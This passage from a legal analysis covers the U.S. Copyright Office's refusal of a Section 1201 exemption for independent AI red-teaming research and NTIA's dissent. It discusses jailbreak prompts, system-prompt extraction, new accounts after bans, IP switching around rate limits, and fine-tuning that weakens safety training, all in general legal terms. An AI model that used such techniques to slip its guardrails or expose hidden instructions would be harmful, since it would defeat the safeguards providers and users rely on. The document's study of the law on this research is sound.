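The petitioners' wording covered any computer program on a device "on which an AI system operates", including programs unrelated to AI. The Register narrowed this to the components of generative AI systems offered as hosted services, because the U.S. Copyright Office had no real evidence about anything else. Nobody had described research on a phone or television with AI built in, or given a specific example of Section 1201 obstructing a study of non-generative AI. Researchers can also download open models such as Meta's and test them on their own computers, where no provider can close their accounts. According to the main study the academics cited, this is why so much independent testing uses Meta's models.

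She was more receptive to arguments about the purpose of the research. Opponents complained that "trustworthiness" had no limits, but one study in the record had used much the same method to test jailbreak prompts on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, from hate speech and malware to legal and financial advice. That persuaded her to treat trustworthiness research as a single category.

The Register set aside the petitioners' permission requirement because nobody with a provider's permission needs an exemption. She considered only unauthorized testing on hosted services, so her reasoning offers little help to someone who breaks the encryption on a household robot to examine the AI inside.

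Within those limits, she found that the research was probably noninfringing. Copyright probably protects at least some of the programs in a hosted AI service, such as the interface and the filters. Whether it protects the model itself is unsettled, and users may never access the model directly. She thought that if the research involved copying, all four factors of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, would favor the researchers. The petitioners had argued that their papers served a different purpose from the AI systems, that the code was functional rather than expressive, that they would reproduce very little of it, and that a study of a chatbot's faults does not compete with the chatbot.

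### The opponents' case

The opponents were film, music and video game associations, the App Association, and the two bodies responsible for the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Their complaint about breadth was a fair criticism of the original wording. Manufacturers are building AI into disc players and televisions, so an exemption for any device with AI on it might have helped people break the copy protection on films. That danger largely disappeared once the Register narrowed the request to hosted services.

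The opponents' argument about cause did more damage to the petition. They said the petitioners had not identified the locks that protected AI models or explained how researchers got past them. The petitioners mentioned password-protected accounts, but nobody was proposing to break a password. The opponents believed the real obstacle was the providers' terms of service, and Englund told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers" who violate those terms. The petitioners replied with a list of barriers and ways around them, which gave the Register something specific to compare with the statute.

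The opponents also argued that an exemption was premature while lawmakers were still working on AI. The Register did not rely on this argument, although she suggested that Congress might wish to act.

### Which practices count as circumvention

**New accounts.** The Register called login systems a "paradigmatic example" of an access control. She said that hacking into one through a back door could violate Section 1201 and other laws. But the petitioners described researchers who log in with valid credentials, either on a new account after a ban or on a colleague's account. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. In a 2004 New York case, the defendant had entered a password that the plaintiff had generated, so the court found that the defendant had not bypassed the password system.

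The housing researcher's second account is therefore much safer under Section 1201 than under the CFAA. The ban may have ended her permission, but she did not circumvent the access control, because her new password worked as the provider intended. The Register added that finding the practice outside Section 1201 did not mean approving of it.

Many hosted services set rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. An access control requires the user to supply something, such as a password, but a rate limit only requires the user to send fewer requests. The Register also thought that researchers who slow down after hitting a limit are complying with it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do so. Switching between internet addresses is less obviously innocent. On that question, she called the record thin and relied on a 2016 Indiana decision about a website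 that blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The court found that the block did not effectively control access because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

**Jailbreak prompts.** The Register found that filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't require a user to supply information or go through a special process before reaching the system or its output. A "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through. Guardrails also make mistakes without an attack, and one study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content. Even if guardrails were access controls, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents them, because the system appears to process it like any other prompt. She thought that adding a string of seemingly random text to a question came closest to traditional circumvention, but she was not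 convinced that it affected the safety training any more than clever wording does.

The error rates are the weaker part of this argument. The statutory definition depends on how a measure ordinarily operates, so one that often fails may still qualify. The stronger part is that a chatbot's guardrails don't require the user to provide anything to gain access. If a provider required a special credential before its chatbot would answer questions on certain subjects, getting past that barrier without the credential would look much more like circumvention.

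Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. The academics cited a study which found that this could weaken the model's safety training, sometimes by accident. The Register thought safety training was unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because harmless customization can weaken it.

### The evidence of deterrence

Her other main reason for refusing the exemption was that it would not solve the researchers' practical problems. Whether or not Section 1201 applied, providers could suspend accounts, restrict purchases, change a model in the middle of a study or hide information about how it works. The petitioners had cited a paper by several of the academics which acknowledged that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

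One study in the record tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots but ran only a small experiment on Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers left Ernie out of their main experiment partly because it was optimized for Chinese and partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The Register accepted this as some evidence that account controls and rate limits hinder research. But the researchers had not said they would have bypassed those measures if the law had allowed it, and they reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

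The other main example involved Reid Southen, who was studying whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. The company banned him twice after he first reported his results, and added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees. The U.S. Copyright Office said there was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim, and that the warning did not name him or mention the section. The academics said elsewhere that such bans could cost researchers hundreds of dollars, but the Register wanted to know how that compared with a typical research budget.

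The petitioners also argued that Section 1201 had a chilling effect, meaning that fear of liability kept people from doing lawful research. As evidence, they cited the paper on safe harbors, which noted that security researchers had once needed an exemption, that OpenAI, in a lawsuit with the New York Times, had accused the newspaper of hacking, and that this petition had been filed. The Register found that none of these showed Section 1201 deterring AI research. She said petitioners do not always need examples of threatened lawsuits, but she considered the lack of them significant here because she doubted that such a lawsuit would succeed.

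This is a hard standard for researchers to meet. Abandoned studies leave few records, and a cautious university lawyer may block a project without saying which law is the problem. The law could also have deterred researchers who misunderstood it. But the petitioners could have supplied a statement from one lab about a project it dropped because of Section 1201, and the Register found no such example.

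She also thought that an unnecessary exemption could do harm. If the Librarian exempted good-faith researchers from a ban that probably did not apply to them, people outside the exemption might appear to be breaking the law. A customer who tries a jailbreak prompt for fun would not be doing good-faith research, and a company could cite the exemption as evidence that such prompts normally violate Section 1201. Her argument assumes that they normally do not. If a court might disagree, researchers would have good reason to want the exemption for protection.

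### The Commerce Department's dissent

In its September 2024 advice, NTIA (2024) supported an exemption modeled largely on the existing one for security research, but without requiring a lawfully acquired device or permission.

NTIA agreed with the Copyright Office that opening a new account after a ban was not circumvention, and that rate limits fell outside Section 1201. It disagreed about using jailbreak prompts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden text that tells the chatbot how to behave. NTIA reasoned that training a model not to reveal this text is a technological measure protecting it, and that a prompt that extracts the text circumvents that measure.

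The Register's reasoning is harder to apply to NTIA's example, extracting a system prompt, than to an ordinary jailbreak. A system prompt already exists, unlike the new text a chatbot produces when it gives discriminatory housing advice. The prompt may also be long enough for copyright to protect, and the provider deliberately hides it from users. The Register replied only that jailbreak prompting "as described in the record" was unlikely to be circumvention, and referred back to her general discussion. A researcher who extracts hidden instructions therefore has less reassurance than one who tests for biased answers.

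NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' statements about being deterred. It argued that a provider's terms do not make Section 1201 irrelevant, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating the statute. This is a good answer to part of the Register's argument about cause, since a researcher might be willing to lose an account but not to risk statutory damages. The Register responded that the researchers' statements were vague and did not identify any research that Section 1201 had stopped.

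The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, gave a broader explanation for the disagreement. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported her view that NTIA tends to consider policy, while the Office considers what Section 1201 authorizes it to do.

Better evidence might not be enough to win a future exemption. The Register said she would have "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on other companies' servers that they have no legal right to use. She mentioned the risk of abuse, the cost of running large numbers of AI requests, and the possible effect on free or cheap services. This is difficult for petitioners because an exemption that required the provider's permission would not help banned researchers, and one that didn't would go well beyond past exemptions.

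### Why the security exemption stayed as it was

The Register gave three reasons for declining NTIA's proposed alternative, a broader reading of the existing security exemption. First, the procedure requires a petition to expand an exemption, and nobody had filed one. Second, it was not clear that the evidence would have supported an expansion, because the two exemptions cover different uses. Third, the existing exemption requires permission, which would still have excluded most of the researchers.

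The first reason does not fully address NTIA's request, which was for an interpretation of words already in the exemption. The Register had interpreted some of the same words in 2021. The third reason is stronger, but a wider reading would still have helped people such as the hired testers Cohen described at the hearing, who had permission from a system's operator but not from the copyright owner of the underlying model.

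The Register gave all three reasons in response to NTIA, not CCIPS, whose letter she mentioned only once. She did not address CCIPS's view that the exemption already covers many kinds of AI security research, though confirming or rejecting it would have helped researchers looking for leaks.

### What researchers gained

Supporters of the petition described the outcome as a partial success. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the refusal "good news" because they put common research techniques outside Section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view.

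The Register's reasoning is better than an exemption in that it does not expire after three years and applies equally to consultants, hobbyists and anyone else who might fail a test of good faith. A researcher who receives a threatening letter can quote it in reply. But a court can reject her interpretation, whereas an exemption would have bound courts while it lasted. The decisions she cited came from district courts, which do not bind one another, and none of them concerned a chatbot. She also qualified most of her conclusions with words such as "likely" and "on this record".

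The record was thin partly because, as NTIA observed, neither supporters nor opponents of exemptions have an incentive to examine whether a measure falls under Section 1201 at all. Researchers who prove that they are not circumventing anything undermine their own request for an exemption, while companies that concede the point lose a possible legal claim. NTIA encouraged the Office to send participants more questions after the hearings when an important issue remained uncertain.

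### The 2027 round

The Register invited researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work. That round began in June 2026, and petitions were due on August 24. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office grouped the requests into ten proposed classes in a notice issued on October 28. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Hearings will follow in the spring.

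The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a petition for the good-faith security research exemption, so that exemption should continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

It is less clear whether any of the ten classes would cover AI red-teaming. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an article for investors, counted 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. He names classes involving captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but does not name all ten. The one passage on AI that he singles out from the notice is about a different activity, compiling training data, for which university researchers may use an existing exemption.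 If nobody petitioned for AI research by the August deadline, the next regular opportunity would be the round for exemptions starting in October 2030. NTIA had warned in 2024 that a three-year cycle makes it hard to keep up with fast-moving technology.
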